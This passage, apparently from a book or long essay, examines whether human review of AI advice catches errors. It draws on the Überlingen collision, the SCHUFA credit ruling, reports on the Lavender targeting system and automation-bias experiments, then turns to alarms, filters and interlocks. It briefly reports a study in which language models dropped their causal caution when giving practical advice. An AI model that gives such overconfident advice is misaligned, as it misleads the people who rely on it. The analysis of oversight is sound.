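If any one of these conditions is missing, approval can become a formality, and the model has about as much control authority as if the hospital had connected it to the pump. It may even be more dangerous than a model that openly acts, because engineers who know no one will check a dose have a reason to test the model thoroughly and set a maximum rate on the pump, but they may skip these precautions if they believe a doctor is checking.

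### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and advises pilots to climb or descend. TCAS is conventional software, and in 2002 it fitted the definition of an adviser because the pilots had to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

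*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, describes the last minute before a Tupolev and a Boeing collided. Forty-three seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich ordered the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's onboard collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain followed the advice. The Tupolev's crew had already begun descending, and when a copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and everyone on both died.

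This was the second path to harm, in which people reject good advice. The Tupolev's crew had little chance of working out that the advice was good. It was dark, the aircraft were closing at about 700 knots, and the controller had told them the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left. They had never practised this situation in a simulator, because their simulators had no TCAS. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice but also described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding a collision. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, because the system had no link to the ground.

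The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. It also assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. Either adviser alone would probably have kept the aircraft apart. TCAS could sometimes reverse its advice, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two were descending at almost the same altitude.

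The investigators recommended that pilots obey TCAS even against a controller's order, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, because they believed a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". Airbus later offered an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre itself. Both changes make the pilot less likely to stop a TCAS error, but they are sensible because a pilot with half a minute and a small display will seldom detect such an error and can easily spoil a correct manoeuvre. The same reasoning does not apply to a doctor who can check on the patient and repeat the blood test.

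### Credit scores and the SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA to explain, it outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

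A credit score is advice by the definition used here, because it takes effect only when a lender acts on it. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

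The CJEU was worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, a credit agency could avoid Article 22 by describing its score as preparation for that decision. The applicant would then have no right to a detailed explanation from the agency, and could not get one from the lender either, because lenders generally do not have the information behind a score. Without that information, a bank employee has nothing to check the score against and is poorly placed to catch an error.

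The ruling depends on how lenders behave, and Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the judges relied on the referring court's description of that behavior. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, adds that the judgment leaves open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it. Counting how often lenders follow the score would not be enough, because a bank that follows 95% of scores may have examined every application and usually agreed, or it may have examined none. A more informative measure would be how often the bank departs from scores that later turn out to be wrong.

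Courts have since strengthened the right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people must receive information clear enough to check the data behind an automated decision and how the company processed it. This account of the ruling comes from a document of Bavaria's state parliament. In September 2025 a court in Lübeck asked the Court of Justice whether companies may send customer data to credit agencies in bulk without consent.

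In April 2026, Germany's parliament adopted a new section of the federal data protection act that permits scoring under conditions and takes effect on 20 November. The text, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), bars scores that use a person's name, age, sex, address, social media data or bank transactions, among other things. On request, whoever produces a score must disclose the data used, the most influential factors, how meaningful the score is, and who received it. People can also contest a decision based on a score and have a human decide, but the section does not require that human to know anything beyond the score. It would therefore help an applicant to request the disclosure first and bring it to the human who decides.

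The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticizes the plan as a retreat from the general ban on fully automated decisions. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early compromise draft among member states dropped the change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will now negotiate the final text with the other EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

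### Target recommendations in Gaza

In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

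One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. Officers also described pressure from superiors to produce more targets. According to the investigation, the military checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and then authorised its wide use.

If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly on it. Confirming that a target was male would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or was using a phone that a militant had once owned. The officers described errors from both shared names and second-hand phones. At 20 seconds per target, one person could approve the entire list in about five working weeks. Many of the strikes hit family homes, so a single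 wrong approval could kill several people.

The Israeli military disputed this account, denying that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The two sides disagree partly about the software but mostly about what analysts did with its output. If the officers are right, Lavender was officially an advisory system but came close to choosing targets in practice. Records of how long each review took and how many targets the analysts rejected might settle the matter, but inspecting the software would not.

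### Advice that fails silently

A wrong number in a design can go unnoticed for years, much longer than a wrong insulin dose, which usually shows within hours. In August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord as its builders lowered it in the water to prepare for attaching the deck. Nobody died, but the loss was about $700 million. The designers had used a program that estimates the stresses in a structure by dividing it into small pieces. They divided the base into pieces that were too large, so the program underestimated the shear stress in some of the walls by 47%, and the designers made those walls too weak.

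The program was conventional and only gave advice, and its output passed through several groups of people before the sinking. Once a wrong figure is in the drawings, however, most later checks won't catch it, because they test whether the structure matches the drawings. A building inspector could confirm that a wall was as thick as the drawing required, and it was. After the accident, engineers did a more careful analysis and predicted that the base would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual depth of about 65 metres. Engineers already knew enough to catch the error before the accident, but nobody had a reason to repeat the calculation.

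Errors in maintenance plans can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose an AI recommends inspecting an aircraft part for cracks every 6,000 flights, but a crack can grow from detectable to dangerous in 5,000. At five flights a day, the first inspection is more than three years away. Before then, people have plenty of time to intervene, but every safe landing looks like evidence that the interval is fine, so nothing prompts them to.

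Some bad advice is never discovered. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google statistics that showed a correlation but could not show that one thing caused the other. Teams that use a new tool may sell more, for example, because the best teams adopted it first. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models withheld judgement about the cause in 92% to 100% of answers. When asked for practical advice about the same statistics, they did so in only 7% to 18%. A short follow-up prompt to reconsider the causal relationships restored this caution in at least 71% of cases.

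The experiment covered six business scenarios and did not test whether managers would act on the advice. But the warning tended to disappear when someone was about to make a decision, which is when a reviewer most needs it. Okumura also observes that causal claims based on weak evidence can keep shaping an organisation's decisions without anyone testing them. A company that buys the tool for every team has no comparison group, so it may never learn that the tool had no effect.

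### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that human operators can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A crumple zone protects the people in the car, but the operators protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Her main cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, she argues, public accounts concentrated on the operators' mistakes and paid less attention to the systems that had confused them. The "liability sink" of Ryan and colleagues is much the same idea. The idea applies especially well to advising AI, because the record shows the reviewer's approval but usually not the reasons for it.

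Accounts of the Überlingen collision differed on who was to blame. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* concentrated on the individuals, while FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* described Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, as the most widely criticised party. BFU listed the controller's late order and the Tupolev's descent as immediate causes. It also blamed contradictory international rules and Skyguide's long tolerance of leaving one controller on duty at night. That controller was covering two workstations, and maintenance work had switched off a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and children in the crash killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four other Skyguide employees of negligent homicide.

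In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the requirement can then do harm, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and reassure the public that a person is checking it. He would make agencies produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they use the algorithm.

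Human review has worked in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused a risk tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They knew what the caller had alleged and could consult official records, so they had the independent evidence that SCHUFA's customers lacked.

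Another defence is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists others, including giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the people it affects, and slowing a process down. A refused borrower may value a hearing even if it rarely changes the result. This is a good argument for human review of loans, but a patient does not benefit from a review that fails to catch a tenfold overdose.

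Holding reviewers responsible may also make them more careful, since a doctor who has to answer for an overdose has a strong reason to check the dose. But this works only if the reviewer can check. The threat of blame does not give more time to an analyst who has only 20 seconds, or show a bank employee how a score was produced. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable here, and a hospital could meet it fairly cheaply. Before using the model on patients, the hospital could put some deliberately wrong doses among the recommendations in a simulated ward and count how many the doctors refuse.

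## How often people follow wrong advice

The formula for an advising AI included *a*, the probability that a doctor adopts a wrong recommendation. Researchers have tried to measure *a* with radiologists, pathologists, army cadets and people who do small paid tasks online, with results ranging from about 4% to about 80%. Some people are easier to mislead than others, but much of the range comes from how each team set up the task and what it counted.

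### Automation bias and related habits

Automation bias takes two forms. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the doctor orders the 10 units on the screen. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes ten British breast-screening readers whose detection rate fell from 71% to 39% on cancers that the AI had missed. Most experiments on advice measure commission errors.

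Automation bias differs from the complacency of the safety driver in Tempe, who had no wrong advice to follow but was not watching the road. A doctor can study a wrong recommendation with full attention and still be persuaded by it, so shorter shifts would do little for the doctor, though they might help the driver.

Anchoring is the pull of the first number a person sees. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a common way to measure it, the weight of advice:

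weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If a doctor would have ordered 1 unit, is advised to order 10 and settles on 2, the weight is about 0.11. A researcher counting accepted recommendations would record this as a refusal, even though the advice doubled the dose.

Moving towards advice is often sensible. If the adviser is about as good as the doctor and makes different mistakes, the average of their answers will usually be closer to the truth than either alone. This implies giving the advice a weight of about 0.5, or moving about halfway towards it. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically move only about 30% of the way.

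Accepting wrong advice can also be sensible. In the earlier example, the dosing model made fewer errors than a doctor working alone. If that doctor cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, the best policy is to accept them all. The doctor then adopts all the model's errors without being careless. The term "automation bias" fits better when the doctor has evidence against the advice, such as a recent blood test, and does not use it.

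A doctor may approve a wrong dose because they lack the evidence to check it, or because they have the evidence and don't look at it. The review is an equally weak barrier in both cases, since the wrong dose reaches the patient. But the doctor needs better evidence in the first case and a reason to look at it in the second.

### Comparing wrong advice with no advice

People make mistakes without any help from a machine. To find out how much harm wrong advice does, a researcher has to compare it with no advice on the same cases:

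effect of wrong advice = P(error | wrong advice) − P(error | no advice)

Suppose radiologists misread 25 of 100 difficult scans when working alone, 40 with wrong advice, and 10 with correct advice. The wrong advice added 15 errors. The 40% error rate alone overstates the effect of wrong advice, because the radiologists would have made most of those errors anyway. The difference of 30 errors between wrong and correct advice also overstates it, because half of that difference is the benefit of correct advice.

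A hospital that already has a model and wants to know how much harm the model's errors do may care about the difference in doctors' performance after good and bad advice. But if it is still deciding whether to buy one, it needs to know how its doctors perform without the model.

### Experiments with doctors

The best-known medical experiment has no such baseline. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

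Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced readers, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Because the three groups did almost equally well with correct suggestions, a hospital that observed only those cases could not have told which readers could catch the AI's errors.

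The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that Dratsch's team acknowledged not comparing these results with reading without AI. The very experienced readers' 82.3% is therefore their score with correct suggestions. If they would have scored 70% alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their score by about 25 points, not 37. The inexperienced readers' drop could be more inflated, since correct suggestions probably helped them more. Even so, it is hard to believe that qualified radiologists would rate only a fifth of mammograms correctly without AI.

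In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and could also use their usual references. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

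Qazi and colleagues published the trial in *NEJM AI* in 2026. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives average reasoning scores of 84.9% for doctors given unaltered advice and 73.3% for those given advice with planted errors. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups were given the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the doctors given the errors must have averaged about 62% on the others, a drop of roughly 23 points. The effect would be larger among doctors who read the bad advice.

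This trial also compared bad advice with good advice, so some of the gap comes from good advice helping the other doctors. Every participant had taken the 20-hour course, so the result does not show whether the course helped, only that doctors who took it could still be misled.

Rosbach and colleagues first asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate without AI what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working model trained on one set of breast-cancer images, and its errors arose naturally when the researchers applied it to images from other sources.

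The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing that determines treatment. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, the AI led an expert from a wrong answer to a right one. By this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good, but the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with it than without it.

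Some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI. Estimates of tumour content vary a lot, and an expert who judges the same image twice, weeks apart, will sometimes give one estimate above 25% and one below. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a diagnostic quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short history and at least one scan. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats. The researchers did not correct or alter GPT-4's errors. When it was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation gave the same answer as the AI in 25% to 31% of cases. Those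 who saw a ranked list of five possibilities gave the AI's first choice in 63% to 80% of such cases.

All of these experiments used stored images or written cases, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. Evidence from patient care is rarer, but clinicians evidently follow wrong advice there too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Clinicians accepted a wrong computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the error led to unnecessary drugs.

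### Cadets and online workers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. To match the cadets, they chose members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant had a few seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then saw a recommendation, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

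In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 9.0% of the time, and cadets did so 3.9% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference. But the cadets also knew more about AI and did better in practice rounds, where they got 77% correct against the public's 52%. In a choice between two answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, after chatbots had made AI errors familiar, while the public took it in 2022.

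Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice (in 45.1% of trials for the public and 44.4% for cadets) far more often than they accepted wrong advice. They call this "algorithm aversion". But about half of the recommendations were correct, so 45% of all trials is about 90% of the trials with correct advice, which is implausibly high. The count seems to include everyone who kept their first answer when the AI was right, even those who had already answered correctly. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people are more inclined to refuse good advice than to accept bad advice.

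People do sometimes reject good advice, with terrible results. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues paid 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", which the worker marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made with such tables. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong.

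Workers caught 82% of the errors where the AI garbled a number and about 77% of those where it took a number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors where it broke a rule about which figures to count, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

Many workers probably got the hard questions wrong because they did not understand the rules, and would have struggled even without the AI's suggestions. In another table, the AI's figure was right, but seeing why required similar knowledge of the rules. Only 21% of workers handled it correctly. Most rejected the correct figure, which they would have accepted if they were simply deferring to the AI. Beck and colleagues could not test this explanation because they had no group working without suggestions.

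### Why the rates differ so much

The percentages from these experiments answer different questions:

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Result | Out of | Comparison without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 suggestions, planted | 55% to 80% rated incorrectly, depending on experience | Mammograms with a wrong suggestion | None |
| Rosbach and colleagues | The model's own errors | 7% changed from right to wrong | All assisted estimates | The same experts, at least two weeks earlier |
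| Spitzer and colleagues | 4 to 7 of 20 diagnoses, depending on format | 25% to 80% matched the AI | Cases with a wrong diagnosis | A separate group |
| Kahn and colleagues | About half, planted | 9.0% of the public and 3.9% of cadets changed from right to wrong | All easier rounds with AI advice | The same person's first answer |
| Beck and colleagues | 4 of 7 suggestions, planted | 18% to 69% missed, depending on the type of error | Wrong suggestions | None |

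In the aircraft experiment, the rate at which wrong advice misled the public is about 9%, 18% or 35%, depending mainly on which cases are counted. The 9.0% is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues put the rate at about 18% for the public and 8% for cadets. That count still includes people whose first answer was already wrong and who had no correct answer to give up. If first answers were as accurate in these rounds as during practice, the public gave up a correct answer after wrong advice about 35% of the time, and cadets about 11%.

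The 7% in pathology would rise in the same way. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for a quarter of the images, and the experts working alone were right on 80% of those. Then 112 correct answers would have been followed by wrong advice, and the 38 reversals would be 34% of them. That is closer than 7% to *a*, the quantity a hospital needs for its formula.

Expertise still matters when the rates being compared share a denominator. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, and pathology experts with longer careers gave the AI's estimate less weight. Experience gives a reviewer a sense of what the answer should be, which is a second source of evidence. But even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

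Advice is also harder to check in some tasks than in others. An online worker can compare two numbers in seconds, but a radiologist who doubts a suggested rating has to judge the mammogram again, which takes as much work as rating it without help. Most people would notice that a dose of 10 units was wrong if the correct dose of 1 unit were next to it on the screen. Far fewer would notice if they had to calculate the dose from the patient's weight and kidney function.

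Planted errors also complicate the comparison. In Dratsch's experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate in a real product. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. Each wrong suggestion could even have a larger effect in practice, because someone who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has less reason to check the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a tool that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

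People can accept a larger share of a tool's errors and still accept fewer errors overall. If a tool is wrong on 300 cases in 1,000 and its users accept half of those errors, they accept 150. Users of a better tool that is wrong on 10 cases in 1,000 might accept nine. A hospital therefore shouldn't choose the worse tool just because its staff are more suspicious of it, but it can't rely on them to catch most of the better tool's remaining errors.

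People could follow wrong advice more or less often at work than in experiments. A doctor with a real patient has more reason to be careful than one reading a test case, but also has less time because other patients are waiting. Participants in an experiment may suspect they are being tested and look harder for errors than they would at work.

It is also unclear whether people treat advice from machines differently from advice from humans. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Kahn and colleagues also found no significant difference between AI and human advice in how often either group changed its answers. Part of what researchers call automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice when unsure. Replacing the insulin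 model with a senior colleague would make a tenfold dose suggestion less likely, but it would not remove that willingness.

### Changing how people review advice

Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own view before they see the AI's. In the aircraft experiment, participants had to answer first, and the researchers reminded them of that answer before they made a final choice. Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggestion along with the mammogram and did much worse. The tasks and the people differed too much to attribute the gap to the order alone. An early answer also records what the reviewer thought before the advice arrived, so a hospital can count how often the AI changes a right answer into a wrong one. However, the doctor must then work out every dose, which takes up most of the time the model was supposed to save.

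More time for each case might help less than expected. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI's advice led the experts to abandon a correct answer in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. Under time pressure, however, they gave the AI's advice more weight, and when it misled them, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without the countdown. These comparisons are rough because each condition had only 19 such reversals.

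Beck and colleagues tested whether people disagree less often when disagreeing takes more work. Some workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections. They missed more real errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. With insulin, a needless query takes a doctor a minute, but failing to catch a tenfold overdose can kill the patient, so a hospital should make it very easy to refuse a dose.

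In the same experiment, Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers a chance of a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top 10% for accuracy, but these workers did no better. The sum was small, and a bonus cannot help someone who does not understand the task. Showing workers three correct or three wrong suggestions at the start made no measurable difference either, so a brief demonstration that the AI makes mistakes may not make people more cautious.

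Attitudes had more influence. About 1,200 of the workers had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and those more sceptical of it caught more of its errors. They also rejected more correct suggestions, but were more accurate overall. The study did not assign workers their attitudes, so the results do not show that making people more sceptical would make them more accurate.

Doctors' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are following wrong advice. The pathology experts felt more confident with the AI than without it, and the more confident they were when using it, the more they relied on it. If doctors were asked "Are you sure?" before approving a dose, those who relied most on the model could therefore be the most confident in answering yes.

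### Explanations and confidence signals

An explanation should help reviewers catch errors by showing where the reasoning went wrong. In the radiology experiment, Spitzer and colleagues tested this by showing some radiologists a step-by-step account of how GPT-4 had reached its diagnosis. They were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than radiologists who worked alone. The gains from a plain diagnosis (5.0 points) and a ranked list (2.5 points) were small enough to be chance.

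In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a model's wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when it came with little or no explanation. The reasoning did not make them noticeably better at rejecting wrong advice. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors, but these figures do not support this conclusion well.

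Part of the improvement came from the model's more accurate diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it had to reason step by step, compared with 75% in the plain format and 65% for the first choice on the ranked list. The step-by-step format still did better in an analysis that accounted for the model's correctness. But its advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format. They note that this restriction also removed the cases where the advice could make the most difference.

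Radiologists shown the ranked list of five diagnoses were the most likely to follow a wrong first choice. Doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early, and a list seems a natural way to encourage this, so the result is a reason not to rely on intuition in design. The comparison rests on only seven cases in which the list's first choice was wrong. The other formats gave the right answer in some of those cases, so the list's wrong answers may have been unusually plausible. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the list made radiologists more critical.

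Findings on other kinds of explanation are just as inconsistent. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data and make decisions. Model cards, which summarise a model's training data, known biases and intended use, reduced automation bias in one study but had no effect in others. Results were also mixed on whether showing people evidence against a recommendation helps. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute much of the inconsistency to poor descriptions of the tasks and too little testing with the people who would use the systems. They also note that too much information can overload users, who then either accept whatever the AI recommends or stop using it.

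Sánchez raises a more basic objection. Many explanations are approximations that a separate method produces after the model has answered, and they may not match how the model reached its answer. Two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output, so a doctor who finds such an explanation convincing has learned little about whether a recommended dose is right.

A confidence signal is simpler, since it indicates how far to trust the advice. Kahn and colleagues tested a crude version by telling participants either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing. Members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. The cadets clearly paid attention to the label, but it could not help them tell good advice from bad,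 because the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation about an aircraft was right.

A more useful signal would vary from case to case. In an article by RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output. Suppose the insulin model is wrong on 20 doses in 1,000 and marks 100 doses as uncertain, including 15 of the wrong ones. A doctor who checks those 100 carefully could catch three quarters of the errors while checking a tenth of the doses. The other five errors would be harder to catch than before, because the doctor would have less reason to check the 900 unmarked doses. The signal helps only if the model tends to mark its wrong doses as uncertain. A model that has misread a patient's weight, for instance, may assign a very high probability to the wrong dose.

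## AI that monitors, filters or blocks

Monitoring AI has three main designs. An alarm alerts a person, who decides what to do. A filter selects which items a person sees. An interlock blocks an action until some condition holds, as when a microwave oven won't start with its door open.

On the ward, doctors write the insulin orders and the model checks them. If the hospital sets the model up as an alarm, a doctor who orders 10 units instead of 1 gets a warning but can still go ahead. As a filter, the model sends suspicious orders to a pharmacist for review, and the rest go straight to the pump. As an interlock, it keeps the pump from starting until the doctor changes the order.

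In any of these designs, the model can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm about a correct order. The design determines what happens next:

| Design | After a miss | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The doctor gets no warning, and the wrong dose goes ahead | The doctor spends a minute rechecking a correct order |
| Filter | The wrong order never reaches the pharmacist | The pharmacist reviews a correct order and has less time for the others |
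| Interlock | The pump delivers the wrong dose | The patient goes without insulin until someone overrides the block |

Like an interlock, a filter acts without anyone's approval, because nobody reviews the orders it lets through.

### A fraud monitor that imposed penalties

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using a program called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. It was conventional software that compared what claimants had reported with what their employers had reported. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If no answer came within ten days, the program could issue a finding of fraud, end the person's benefits, and demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount. The state then took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

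Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the program had made without staff involvement and concluded that 93% were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused.

If the program had only alerted an investigator, who then had to check the file, it would have wasted a great deal of the investigator's time, but most of these people would probably have kept their money. Stopping a payment itself harms someone who has just lost a job, even though it can look cautious to an agency that worries about fraud.

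A filter's mistakes are harder to find than Michigan's, because the people affected may not know a filter was involved. If a filter passes only the 50 most suspicious of 2,000 orders to a pharmacist, the pharmacy's records show how many of those 50 were wrong but not how many of the other 1,950 were.

### Why misses stay hidden

When a doctor writes the order and the model checks it, a wrong dose reaches the patient only if several things go wrong together:

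P(hazard) = h × m × b

As before, h is the probability that the doctor's own judgement is wrong, and b is the probability that every later barrier misses the error. The new term, m, is the probability that the monitor misses the error. If the doctor is wrong on 50 orders in 1,000 and the monitor misses a tenth of those, 5 wrong orders get past the monitor.

If h stays the same, adding a monitor can only lower the formula's result, because it multiplies that result by m. But h can rise if doctors take less care once they know that something is checking their orders. If a monitor catches half of all errors but doctors start making twice as many, the same number get through.

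A gap in what the monitor can detect is a latent failure. Like a flat battery in a smoke alarm, it does no harm until something else goes wrong. Suppose a software update stops the model from reading doses written as ".5", and doctors write a dangerous order of that kind about once every two months. The fault can go unnoticed for weeks, because staff would also see no alerts from a working monitor if there were no dangerous orders. If the model ran the pump, the same fault could produce wrong doses on the first day. At Überlingen, maintenance work had switched off the controller's visual alert, which made no difference until two aircraft were converging.

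### How many alarms are real

Three numbers determine what share of a monitor's alarms are real. Prevalence, p, is the share of all cases that have the problem. The detection rate, d, is the share of those cases that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless cases that it also flags. Real alarms therefore make up p × d of all cases, and false alarms make up (1 − p) × f, so:

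share of alarms that are real = (p × d) / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. It can be very low even for a monitor that sounds accurate. Take 100,000 insulin orders, of which 1 in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, and a model that detects 90% of dangerous orders and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones:

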